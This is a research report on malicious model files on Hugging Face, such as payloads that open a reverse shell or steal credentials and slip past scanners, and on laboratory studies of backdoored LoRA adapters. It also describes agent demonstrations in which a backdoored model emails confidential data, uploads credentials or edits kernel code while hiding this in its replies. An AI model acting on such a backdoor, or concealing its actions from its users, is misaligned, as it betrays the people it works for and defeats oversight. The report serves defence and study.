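*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) found that when PyTorch's standard loading function opened the malicious files on an isolated machine, hidden code ran during loading, before anyone could have sent the model a prompt. The code started a command shell and ran commands that reveal the current user, the machine's name and the operating system version. It read /etc/passwd, which lists the accounts on a Linux machine, and collected environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. It also opened encrypted connections to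 four outside internet addresses.

In a May report, Ali listed data theft as a possibility, but in a November paper, Ali and Case stated that the code had sent out the data it gathered. They may have inferred this from their monitoring tool, which can link a file read to a later transmission by comparing the number of bytes in each.

Ali found the test-lora-weights repository with a tool called ModelShield. The tool runs each model in a separate process and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. Ali and Case ran it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It detected test-lora-weights three days after the repository's first commit. Hugging Face's own scanner had already flagged the files as unsafe, but people could still download them, and the repository was still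 online in September.

It is unclear whether this was an attack or a test. The name suggests a test, and the repository's download count was zero. That count must miss some downloads, since ModelShield itself had to fetch the files, but it gives no evidence that anyone else downloaded them. But someone testing a scanner does not need to collect environment variables or contact outside addresses. In an older collection of 84 malicious model files that Ali and Case used to test their tool, 16 only printed text. Ali concluded that the behaviour was consistent with malicious activity, and Ali and Case counted the repository as one of two samples of real malware among the 105,000 models.

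The internet addresses don't show whether an attacker or a tester used them. Ali suggested that several addresses might indicate backup servers or infrastructure for receiving stolen data. But Whisper Canon's *webhook.checkstep.com* page, which records where that hostname points, lists the same two IPv4 addresses for another company's webhook, an address that receives automated messages. This suggests that the addresses belong to a shared service with many customers, which either could have used.

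The files were dangerous to open whatever the uploader intended, though not necessarily on every system. Ali and Case's test environments used PyTorch 2.4.0 and 1.13.1, both older than 2.6.0, which fixed the weights_only option. A serving program that used this option with version 2.6.0 or later should have refused to run the payload. Neither report describes loading the files into a serving program such as vLLM, or mentions any usable adapter weights in them. The case is evidence that someone put a working code payload in a repository labelled as an adapter, but not that a model was backdoored or that anyone was harmed.

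### Other code payloads and ordinary malware

ModelShield detected 41 malicious models in the same scan, or about one in 2,600. It detected 105 more among a further 224,164 Hugging Face models scanned up to 19 August 2026, or about one in 2,100. Verma and Patel cite an earlier study by JFrog that found a similar rate, with 400 malicious models among more than a million. Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs.

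Most of the 41 look like the work of people testing scanners. The names of 31 contain "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and 35 had no recorded downloads. Some uploaders may have hoped for a reward, since Protect AI gets reports for its scanner from a community of bounty hunters. A count of malicious files on a hub therefore overstates the number of attacks. These counts are also little evidence about adapters in particular, because only one listed repository, test-lora-weights, mentions LoRA in its name.

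Several reports describe more serious attempts. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the files probably escaped detection because they used a different compression format. The scanner also had trouble with broken pickle files because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs each instruction as it arrives, so a payload near the start can run before Python reaches the broken part. Hugging Face quickly removed the models.

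*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a March 2026 case that exploited another gap between scanners and PyTorch. The malicious file used an old archive format that PyTorch still opens but scanners could not read. Opening it created a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The scanners displayed either "No issue" or "Queued". A size check would have exposed the file, because it was 10.2 KB and a real model with the stated design would need about 300 MB. Ali and Case later ran four common scanners on all 41 malicious models, and detection rates ranged from 29% to 93%.

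The largest incident relied on a script rather than a model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter repository with instructions to run the script. The script displayed fake training output and then, on Windows, downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered the numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names in two machine-generated patterns.

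HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six other repositories. Five had names containing "GGUF", another format that holds only weights. A safe weights format does not protect someone who also runs a script from the repository.

| Case | What it appeared to be | What it contained | Recorded downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PyTorch models, January 2025 (ReversingLabs) | Models | Code payloads | Not reported |
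| lqc_model, March 2026 (Ali and Case) | A full Qwen2 model | Code payload, no real weights | 108 |
| test-lora-weights, May 2026 (Ali) | A LoRA adapter | Code payload | 0 |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 (HiddenLayer) | A full OpenAI model | Ordinary malware, started by a script | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| minilm-finetuned, by August 2026 (Ali and Case) | A full MiniLM model | Code payload | 126 |
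| aaaadsdf, by August 2026 (Ali and Case) | A full Llama model | Code payload that collected credentials and opened a reverse shell | Not reported |

Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. One of the 41, an openly labelled proof of concept, had 192 downloads, more than the disguised Qwen2 model. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, and someone who downloads a file may never open it.

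### Why there is no confirmed behavioural attack

None of these incidents involved a behavioural payload. Verma and Patel warn at length about models with learned backdoors, but their table of real incidents contains no such adapter. The nearest entry describes attackers tampering with models through software package repositories. The research papers on adapter backdoors describe attacks that researchers built themselves. A confirmed case could still exist in a little-noticed report, but specialists have not written about one.

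One explanation is that such attacks are rare. A code payload can give an attacker control of a machine as soon as someone opens the file. With a behavioural payload, the attacker has to wait for someone to choose the adapter, use it for something valuable and supply the trigger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker controls neither whether someone downloads the adapter nor whether they mention the trigger. Code payloads are an easier way to steal passwords, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that criminals use them for this.

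The effort of making malicious adapters is a weaker reason to expect them to be rare. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor adapter once and merged it with several existing adapters without further training. An attacker could use this method to produce many backdoored adapters that still perform their advertised tasks well. The method would suit someone who wanted to influence a model's answers, for example about a political candidate, more than someone who wanted access to a machine.

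Weak detection could also explain the lack of cases. ModelShield would almost certainly have missed a behavioural backdoor in any of the models it scanned. It gives a language model a made-up sequence of tokens, which is unlikely to contain the trigger. Even if the trigger appeared, a model makes the same kinds of system calls whether its answer is true or false. Because ModelShield detects only the effects of code, its failure to find other payloads is no evidence about behavioural backdoors.

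Victims might also fail to recognise an attack. Language models make mistakes without any attacker, and Verma and Patel point out that it is often unclear what counts as manipulated when answers are open-ended. If an insurer's adapter approved a few suspicious claims, the staff would probably suspect poor training first, and they might be unable to reproduce the answers without knowing the trigger.

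Even a victim who identified a malicious adapter might not disclose it publicly, since companies often have reasons to keep security failures private. Liu and colleagues note that people mainly use LoRAs on their own machines, where no outsider monitors the outputs, and that role-playing communities share them in semi-private groups. An attack in these settings could affect many people without leading to a formal report.

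The probability that no case has been published depends heavily on detection and reporting. If hubs hold 100 backdoored adapters, and each has an independent 1% chance of being discovered and publicly reported, the probability of no published case is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That probability rises to about 90% if the chance for each adapter is 0.1%, and falls below 0.01% if the chance is 10%. Nobody has measured the real chance, but the scanners now in use give little reason to think it is high. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent attacks with obvious effects, but only slight evidence against a small number of subtle ones.

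To confirm a case, an investigator would need the adapter file the victim used and a trigger that reliably reproduces the harmful behaviour. They would also need evidence that the behaviour was deliberate, since careless training can also produce strange responses to particular phrases. Hubs could help by keeping private copies of the adapters they remove, so that investigators can still test them for triggers.

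## Controlled experiments on backdoored adapters

The evidence that backdoored adapters work comes from laboratory experiments. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest, which used Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and two adapters, one for writing code and one for solving mathematics problems.

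### A few poisoned examples

The coding adapter learned from about 20,000 ordinary examples and the mathematics adapter from about 800. To add a backdoor, Liu and colleagues needed only 1 to 2% as many malicious examples, or about 200 to 400 for coding and 8 to 16 for mathematics.

One backdoor made the model mention a chosen brand in answers about a different company. The brand appeared in none of these answers with the clean coding adapter, in 85% with the poisoned coding adapter, and in 92.5% with the poisoned mathematics adapter. Another backdoor made answers about a politician more hostile. GPT-3.5 rated how positive the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the coding adapter's score fell from 73 to 30.

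Coding ability barely changed. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Llama-2-7B solved 17.4% without an adapter, 19.8% with the clean adapter, 19.4% with the brand backdoor and 22% with the politician backdoor. A backdoor is unlikely to make a model better at programming, so differences of about two points, such as the politician backdoor's lead over the clean adapter, are probably chance. That supports the finding that the backdoors did little damage, but the clean adapter's 2.4-point gain over the base model may also be partly chance.

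The attack tests seem to have used only about 40 questions each, since the brand rates are all multiples of 2.5%. With 34 hits out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be between 71% and 93%, still far above the clean adapter's rate of zero.

Some servers apply several adapters at once, so Liu and colleagues also merged each poisoned adapter with the clean one for the other task. This weakened the backdoor without removing it, reducing the brand rate from 92.5% to 80% for the poisoned mathematics adapter and from 85% to 55% for the poisoned coding adapter. They then trained a defensive adapter on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger. Merging it with the poisoned mathematics adapter reduced the brand rate to 75%, and doubling the defensive adapter's training data reduced the rate further. A real defender could not easily use this method, because it requires knowing the trigger.

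### One backdoor merged into many adapters

In the main 2024 experiment, the attacker had to train each poisoned adapter separately. In *LoRATK*, the 2025 version of the study, Liu and colleagues avoided this by merging one backdoor adapter into many task adapters. They trained the task adapters themselves, as stand-ins for published ones.

Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task adapters covered commonsense reasoning (eight benchmarks), medical exam questions and coding. When a trigger appeared, each backdoor made the model either insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or comply with a harmful one.

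The success of a merge depended on which parts of the model the backdoor adapter changed. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which relates a token to other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An adapter can change matrices in either part or both, and publishers make different choices. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor adapter that changed only the feed-forward part, then merged it with task adapters in five layouts. When a task adapter changes only attention, the two do not overlap, so the merged file contains both sets of matrices.

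| Task | Accuracy with the clean adapter | Accuracy after the merge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.53% | 84.82% | 95.83% |
| Medical exam questions | 65.03% | 62.68% | 98.00% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 43.7% | 34.87% | 99.60% |

Without any adapter, the model scored 70.38% on commonsense reasoning. The clean adapter raised the score by about 17 points, and the backdoored version raised it by more than 14.

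An attacker could usually do better than this average, because one of the five layouts lowers it. That layout changes only the query and key matrices, two of the four kinds of attention matrix, and its accuracy fell to 75.89% after the merge. The other four layouts averaged 87.06%, less than one point below their clean versions. An attacker would rarely need the query-and-key layout, since it was never among the four most common for the four base models that Liu and colleagues checked on Hugging Face.

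The alternatives to merging had clearer drawbacks. When Liu and colleagues trained a finished task adapter further on malicious examples, the attack success rate was 99.83%, but commonsense accuracy fell to 41.28%, far below that of the model with no adapter. Training a new adapter on ordinary and malicious examples together gave 87.44% accuracy and 99.70% attack success, but the attacker then needs data and a new training run for every task, which limits how many adapters they can produce.

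Merging was less reliable on Mistral-7B, another open model. With all three triggers in each attack prompt, the feed-forward merge succeeded in 83.03% of commonsense tests overall, but in only 33.83% when the task adapter changed every part of the model. The lower rate is an average over three backdoors, so probably one worked and the other two failed. Adapters that change every part of the model are also the most common type published for a slightly older version of Mistral-7B. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, a similar merge reached about 97% on both medical and coding tasks.

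Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the amount of random variation is unknown. The success rate for harmful requests is also hard to interpret, because they counted any answer that did not match a known refusal as a success. Harmless fine-tuning alone can weaken a model's refusals, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, so the model might have given some of these answers without the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested the other two backdoors with an incomplete trigger, which produced insults 4.2% of the time and refusals 3.6% of the time.

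### What the loss in coding accuracy means

A fall from 43.7% to 34.87% means that the model solves about a fifth fewer coding problems. This weakens the claim that a backdoored adapter still looks useful, to a degree that depends on what the user compares it with. Liu and colleagues argue that people will download such an adapter because it improves on the base model. Their coding results compare it with the clean adapter, not the base model, so they do not establish that the backdoored adapter is better than no adapter.

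The loss varied with the adapter's layout and the arrangement of triggers. Adapters that changed all four attention matrices lost about 2 points, from 44.6% to 42.67%, while the two layouts most common on Hugging Face each lost about 13 points. When every malicious example contained all three triggers instead of one, average coding accuracy after the merge was 40.72%, only 3 points below the clean adapter. On Mistral-7B, the same arrangement reduced it from 34.3% to 19.65%.

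An attacker can measure these losses before publishing and upload only the merges that worked well. The share of merges that turn out well enough therefore matters more to the attacker than the average loss. Testing each merge slows mass production, but running a benchmark usually takes less compute than training a new adapter for every task.

Most users would probably not notice the average drop in accuracy. Out of ten problems, the clean adapter would solve four or five and the backdoored one three or four. Telling them apart reliably would take several hundred problems. A company that runs a benchmark of that size before adopting an adapter might reject the backdoored one for poor performance without suspecting an attack.

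### What feed-forward layers offer defenders

When Liu and colleagues deleted the feed-forward matrices from a backdoor adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, its attack success rate fell from 100% to zero. The rate stayed at 100% when they instead deleted any one kind of attention matrix.

The 2024 results were less clear-cut. Deleting the feed-forward matrices from the poisoned mathematics adapter reduced the brand rate from 92.5% to 35% without lowering its mathematics score. For the politician backdoor, Liu and colleagues found that deleting the attention value matrices was nearly as effective as deleting the feed-forward matrices. The first raised the positivity score from 32 to 63, and the second raised it to 69. The clean adapter scored 76.

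A hub could use this pattern to look for adapters with unusual layouts. Many adapters change only the query and value matrices, and merging one of these with a feed-forward backdoor produces a layout that publishers rarely choose. Of 796 LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 789 had one of the four most common layouts, so a hub could flag adapters with any other layout for review with few false alarms.

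However, Liu and colleagues designed a merge that avoids this check. It fills in the missing attention matrices from a second backdoor adapter, so the result has a common layout. Commonsense accuracy was 84.73% and attack success was 95.76%, almost the same as before. The check also does not help against adapters that already change every part of the model, which make up 70% of adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

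An operator could instead delete the feed-forward matrices, where a backdoor may tend to collect, from a downloaded adapter and test whether it still performs its task. Deleting them would not have reduced the 2024 mathematics adapter's performance, but other adapters may store much of what they learned in those matrices. Deletion also does not guarantee safety, because an attacker can put the backdoor elsewhere. In *LoRATK*, adapters trained from the start on both ordinary and malicious examples reached 100% attack success while changing only the query and value matrices.

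### Attackers with different kinds of access

Several other teams have tested attackers who have different amounts of information. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who have only a consumer graphics card. If these attackers have a dataset of about 10,000 examples that suits the victims' needs, they can poison part of it and use a stronger language model to make the malicious text read naturally. Without such a dataset, they can train a heavily poisoned adapter on unrelated data and add it to a popular published one, much as in *LoRATK*.

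A medical adapter for ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English model, recommended the attacker's drug on more than 92.5% of prompts with the trigger after training on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. In another test, the attacker's goal was to make a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights include a web link in its answers. With 5% of the data poisoned, simple poisoning succeeded about half the time and the merging method nearly always. The poisoned adapters' ordinary answers scored about as highly as those of clean adapters, both on automatic metrics and in ratings by GPT-4 and human volunteers. Dong and colleagues also tested agents that can use tools.

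Simple poisoning of the LLaMA models needed around 30% malicious examples to work reliably, whereas 1 to 2% was enough in the 2024 experiment. The share needed depends on the model, the trigger and the behaviour that the attacker wants.

Attackers often cannot get the data behind a published adapter. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues found that 276 of 311 adapters (89%) lacked fully public training data. They assume an attacker who has only the adapter's weights, configuration and description. The attacker uses the adapter to generate new examples, trains a poisoned version on them, and merges that version with the original. The merge keeps more of the original weights where they matter most to the task.

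Chen and colleagues tested this on adapters that others had published, mostly for 7-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 generation. The four main targets judged whether chatbot answers were safe, held general conversations, masked personal data and answered medical questions. After the attack, their task scores changed by between −1.4 and +2.3 points. Of these four, the attack succeeded most often on the safety judge, which labelled malicious content as safe on 82% of triggered inputs, and least often on the medical adapter, at 67%. It succeeded about 94% of the time on each of two further adapters, for Russian satirical news and database queries.

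The backdoors also sometimes activated without the full trigger. On test prompts without the trigger, the medical adapter recommended the attacker's product 33.8% of the time, and the chatbot gave the attacker's kind of answer 34.5% of the time. The clean versions did neither. The rates were much higher, at 60% and 78%, when Chen and colleagues instead trained the published adapters further on malicious data. The safety judge was much more precise, wrongly passing 6.8% of unsafe inputs that lacked the full trigger, compared with 4.7% for the clean version.

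*JailbreakLoRA* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls the whole training process. The attacker trains the adapter to perform several useful tasks and to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. These goals can interfere with each other during training, and the method reduces that interference. Wei and colleagues report a 16.0% improvement in attack success over earlier adapter attacks and a 16.5% average improvement in task performance. Both comparisons are with other attacks, so they do not show how the poisoned adapter compares with a clean one.

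| Study | Base models | What the attacker has | Effect on the task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | A task adapter and a few malicious examples | Coding: 19.8% to 19.4% | 85% for the brand backdoor |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | Published task adapters, but not their training data | On Llama, commonsense: 87.53% to 84.82%; coding: 43.7% to 34.87% | On Llama, 95.83% and 99.60% |
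| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA (7B, 13B, 33B), ChatGLM2-6B | Either suitable task data or a published adapter | Answers rated about as good as with clean adapters | Over 92.5% for the medical adapter; nearly 100% in one LLaMA-13B test |
| Chen and colleagues | Mostly 7B models of the Llama 2 generation | A published adapter's weights, configuration and description | From 1.4 points lower to 2.3 points higher on the main targets | 67 to 82% on the main targets |
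| Wei and colleagues | Not named in the abstract | Full control of training | 16.5% better than earlier attacks | 16.0% better than earlier attacks |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different triggers, goals and ways of counting success. Two other teams tested Dong and colleagues' merging method and got very different results. Its attack success rate was 89.53% on commonsense tasks and 99.56% on coding in *LoRATK*, but ranged from 21% to 64% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but differences this large suggest that no single success rate describes an attack.

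### Whether users would choose such an adapter

Liu and colleagues argue that people have more reason to download a stranger's adapter than a stranger's model, because no central company supplies adapters for every task and a small file is easy to try. They are answering a common objection to backdoor research, that people can get tested models from well-known companies instead. Wei and colleagues similarly start from the idea that people adopt an adapter for what it adds to the model, so an attack that ruins the adapter's performance on its task will not spread.

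This reply is convincing but incomplete, because a backdoored copy has to compete with the original adapter as well as the base model. In most of the tests above, the clean adapter was at least as good, so someone comparing the two on quality would have no reason to prefer the copy. The original would also usually have been on the hub for longer and have more downloads.

The attacker therefore needs another advantage. They could combine skills that no single published adapter offers together, or promote the adapter on social media, as Dong and colleagues suggest. They could also copy the clean adapter's benchmark score into the description of the backdoored one.

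Role-playing adapters may be the easiest to spread. Users often cannot get a good imitation of a particular character from the base model, and judging one is partly a matter of taste. When Liu and colleagues added a backdoor to an adapter that imitated a television character, its imitation score fell only from 26.79 to 26.16, and the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time.

None of these experiments measured which adapters users choose. Researchers could study adoption safely by asking people to choose among harmless adapters with different descriptions, scores and download counts.

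### Whether the trigger would occur

Attack success rates don't measure how often the trigger occurs in real use, which depends on the kind of trigger. If the trigger is a topic, such as a politician or a disease, users bring it up on their own, so the attacker does not need to contact them or know who they are. If 1 in 1,000 questions concerns the chosen topic and the backdoor works 85% of the time, a service that answers 100,000 questions would give about 85 manipulated answers.

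Broad topics, however, are harder to learn precisely. The two backdoors with the highest false-trigger rates in Chen and colleagues' main tests both used topics as triggers. If the medical adapter received 10,000 questions, 100 of them on the chosen topic, then at the measured rates it would recommend the product in about 67 of those 100 answers and in about 3,350 of the other 9,900. Ordinary questions might trigger it less often than the test prompts did, but a product that appeared in even roughly a third of all answers would be hard to miss.

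An unusual word or a fixed sentence can be a more precise trigger, but victims are unlikely to type it by accident. *LoRATK*'s main results used such triggers, so its high success rates do not show how the backdoor would behave with naturally occurring ones. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that almost any reasonable phrase could serve as a trigger. They also warn against assuming, without testing, that their results apply to other malicious behaviours.

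An attacker can sometimes supply an unusual trigger themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest that the attacker could place it in documents the victim will process with the model, or use the adapter's description to encourage users to include a certain phrase. An attacker who can send requests to a shared service could also type the trigger directly. A safety judge is particularly exposed to this, because some of the people whose messages it checks want to evade it.

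How useful a backdoor is to an attacker also depends on its goal and on who runs the model. A backdoor that removes refusals is of little use against someone running a model on their own computer, because that person would have to type both the trigger and the harmful request. It is more useful against a company whose public service relies on those refusals. A backdoor that promotes a product or insults a politician works in either setting, provided the topic comes up.

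### Whether the results apply to current models

The newest base models named in these studies date from 2024, and the largest has 33 billion weights. Companies now use newer and often much larger models, and results from older models do not always carry over to them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended strongly on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but were less effective on modern open ones. Backdoors meant to spread from one language to another had worked almost perfectly on larger models but failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

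Those attacks differ from training a malicious adapter, and adapter backdoors probably work on current models too. A model that can learn a useful task through an adapter can probably also learn to answer differently when a certain topic appears. The attacker can train on the current model, check the result and try again if it fails. Larger size did not protect the models in these experiments. Dong and colleagues found LLaMA-7B harder to attack than the 13B and 33B versions, and the attack in *LoRATK* still worked on Qwen2.5-14B.

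The exact success rates and task losses are much less likely to carry over. *LoRATK*'s results differed widely between Llama and Mistral models of similar size. None of the base models named above is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its feed-forward sub-networks. A backdoor stored in feed-forward matrices might be weaker in such a model if the trigger does not consistently reach the right sub-networks, but an attacker might train it to work in all of them. A stranger's adapter is also less useful if a newer base model already does the task well.

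A backdoor can also survive a change of base model. In 2024, Liu and colleagues applied their poisoned Llama-2-7B adapters, without further training, to Llama-2-chat, a version Meta had trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The brand backdoor in the mathematics adapter still worked 60% of the time, and the adapter still improved the model's mathematics score. The coding adapter's backdoor worked only 15% of the time. Even the clean coding adapter made Llama-2-chat slightly worse at programming, so an operator who tested it would have had a reason to drop it.

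## Demonstrations against agents that can use tools

Most laboratory studies of backdoored adapters measure what a model writes. A person who gets a biased or hostile answer may believe it, but can also check or ignore it. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a web browser or a command line, so a backdoor can cause harm before anyone reads the answer.

The model writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, and a separate program called a harness carries out the call and returns the result. The harness usually acts with the user's permissions. If an employee can email people outside the company, so can the agent, and the mail server handles the agent's messages like any others from that employee. Swapping adapters doesn't remove the tools, so a model with a malicious adapter can use every tool it could use before.

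### An assistant that emails confidential data

*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrated in June an adapter trained to make a pharmaceutical researcher's AI assistant send confidential drug data to an outside address. Kaplan works at Origin, which is building software to monitor agents. The base model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion weights. The adapter learned from about 200 synthetic examples, of which half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals and half taught the model to send out the data.

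In the published example, the researcher gives the assistant unpublished measurements for a new compound and asks for help writing a section on its stability. The model first writes a plan in a reasoning block that a chat window may hide. It then calls the email tool to send the compound's code, the measurements and the project's name to an address it learned during training. The visible reply is three short notes about the compound and doesn't mention the email.

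Many companies run open models on their own machines to keep confidential data in-house. Kaplan argues that this protects them from an untrustworthy hosting company but not from a model that can send email. Security advice for agents concentrates on untrusted input, such as a web page with hidden instructions, but an attacker doesn't need such input if training has already put the instructions in the weights.

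In September 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, reproduced the demonstration with Origin's code and vLLM. The adapter took up 35 MB. Training it took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card and used 130 examples that contained the theft and 140 clean ones. Some of the clean examples showed legitimate emails so that the model would still use the tool properly for ordinary requests.

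Red Hat loaded the adapter into a running server through vLLM's load endpoint, sent four prompts and then unloaded it. Two prompts contained confidential data, and both times the model used the email tool to send it to the outside address. The other two prompts asked the model to email a colleague and to answer a question about public information. It emailed the right person and answered the question without leaking anything. Without the adapter, the base model leaked nothing on the same four prompts.

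The adapter, the hot swap and the tool calls were real, but the drug data and email addresses were invented. Neither Red Hat's email tool nor Kaplan's sent any email, and Red Hat's wrote each message to a local file. Neither demonstration involved a real mail server or the filters that a company might apply to outgoing mail.

Four prompts are too few to measure reliability, and neither Kaplan nor Red Hat reports a rate of false activations. A backdoor that misfired on half of ordinary requests would have a one in four chance of passing Red Hat's two control prompts. Reliability may also depend on how the operator stores the model. Origin's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-BD*, the page for a copy of the model with the adapter merged in, reports that one form of 8-bit quantisation destroys the backdoor. Two 4-bit versions keep the backdoor.

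The visible reply was also less helpful than Kaplan suggests. The researcher had asked for help writing a section. In Red Hat's test, the base model offered a template, but the backdoored model returned three vague notes.

Red Hat warns that an attacker who can reach the load endpoint could load a malicious adapter, use it and unload it in three requests. In Red Hat's example, the adapter file is already on the server, so the attacker would also need a way to put it there. Red Hat advises operators to turn off runtime loading in production and load approved adapters at startup. This closes the endpoint, but it would not help the laboratory in Red Hat's opening scenario, because the laboratory chooses the malicious adapter itself. Red Hat says that enabling runtime loading in production is not unusual, but gives no figures.

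### Tests with more prompts

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a larger test from AISLE, which sells a security platform. Mada used LoRA to put the same backdoor into five open-weight models with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The adapter was used to alter each model as a whole, and Mada did not test switching adapters on a server. Three of the five are mixture-of-experts models, so such attacks are not limited to the conventional designs used in most earlier adapter studies.

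The models had to fix security flaws by calling an editing tool. When the code came from the Linux kernel, they also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". The line appeared in all 613 fixes to kernel code and in none of the 328 fixes to other code. The real fix was correct every time. Mada puts the compute cost at about $30.

These perfect scores are less informative than they look. Of the 613 kernel prompts, 463 used only four files that Mada had kept out of training, so many of the prompts probably resemble each other. The sample functions also appear to have been written for the test. The inserted line was always the same, whereas a vulnerability useful to an attacker would have to fit the surrounding code and escape a reviewer's notice. Mada expects that a model could learn to do this but did not test it.

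In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured an attack closer to Origin's. They trained agents that run commands for software engineers. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents added a command to upload the user's credentials to a nonexistent storage address. Each of the six backdoored versions did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the date trigger and at most 0.6% of requests without it.

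None of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload in the main test. The original base model mentioned it in over 90% of its responses when Pallakonda and colleagues showed it the same command and result. The backdoored agents had learned to omit the upload because the replies in their training examples never referred to the command. So an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence of what it did.

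| Demonstration | Tests with the trigger | Tests without the trigger | What happened to the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | One published example | No results reported | The email tool sent nothing |
| Red Hat | 2, both successful | 2, no false activations | The email tool wrote to a local file |
| Mada | 613 per model, all successful | 328 per model, no false activations | The added line only printed a word |
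| Pallakonda and colleagues | 1,000 per model, at least 99.6% successful | 1,000 per model, at most 0.6% false activations | The storage address did not exist |

These demonstrations show that the attack is possible and that training takes only minutes or hours on one graphics card. How many examples an attacker needs is less certain. In 161 training runs on one model, Pallakonda and colleagues never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 malicious examples, far more than the 130 in Red Hat's reproduction. The results do not conflict, because the models and triggers differ, but a dataset as small as Origin's may not be enough for other attacks.

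These demonstrations don't show how often attackers use such adapters or how reliably one would work in a real company. The 99.6% figure comes from synthetic requests of the same kind as the training data. Red Hat reused Origin's code, so its success confirms that the code works on another machine but provides little evidence about other adapters.

The companies also have products to sell. Kaplan concludes that defenders should watch what agents do, which is the purpose of Origin's software, and Red Hat recommends three of its own products. Mada's article ends by promoting AISLE's platform. These interests give the companies a reason to choose striking examples and present their own products as the answer, though they do not make the results wrong.

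### Limiting connections and tools

An operator who doesn't know that the adapter is malicious can still stop a transfer by limiting the outside addresses that a program can reach. The limits have to cover the machine that runs the tools, because the model server only returns text. Red Hat says its controls would block the outgoing email, but its sample network policy restricts only incoming connections to the vLLM server. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that an outbound policy limits a program to an approved list of connections.

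The list of approved network destinations has to include every service the agent needs for its work. An assistant that sends email must reach the company's mail server, which can deliver stolen data to any address. Services that seem harmless can also leak data. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) found that a backdoored adapter could leak a secret through a firewall that blocked everything except DNS lookups, but restricting lookups to approved domains stopped the leak.

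Narrower permissions for the email tool would have worked better in Origin's case. If the harness had allowed messages only to the laboratory's own addresses, it would have blocked the theft and still delivered the legitimate email to a colleague. This rule is harder to keep when researchers work with outside partners, and it fails if the attacker controls an internal mailbox.

The harness has to enforce any rule against running commands, because instructions to the model may have no effect. Haryati and Zychlinski used system prompts to tell their model not to run commands on its own initiative, but it still ran the hidden command in all 20 tests. When they removed the tool for running commands, the model did nothing harmful.

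Removing one tool does not prevent a leak if another can send out the same data. Origin's assistant could also search the web, and a search query can contain confidential text. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an agent that collected stored information about the user and sent it out in calls that looked like ordinary retrieval. An operator who allows retrieval would need to restrict where queries go and what they contain.

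Neither kind of limit would have stopped AISLE's backdoor, because the agent needs permission to edit code and the harmful line is part of the edit. The company would then distribute that line with its own software.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Operators may loosen restrictions that get in the way of useful work, which leaves more for people to check.

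### Checking tool calls

A harness can require the user's approval before running each tool call. In Origin's example, the researcher had asked only for help with writing, so seeing an email to an unfamiliar address would have given them a good reason to refuse. Approval is less useful when the malicious action looks like part of the task. If the researcher had asked the assistant to email an outside partner, a copy of the data hidden in a long message would have been easier to miss.

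People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. Hyrax reports that they blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

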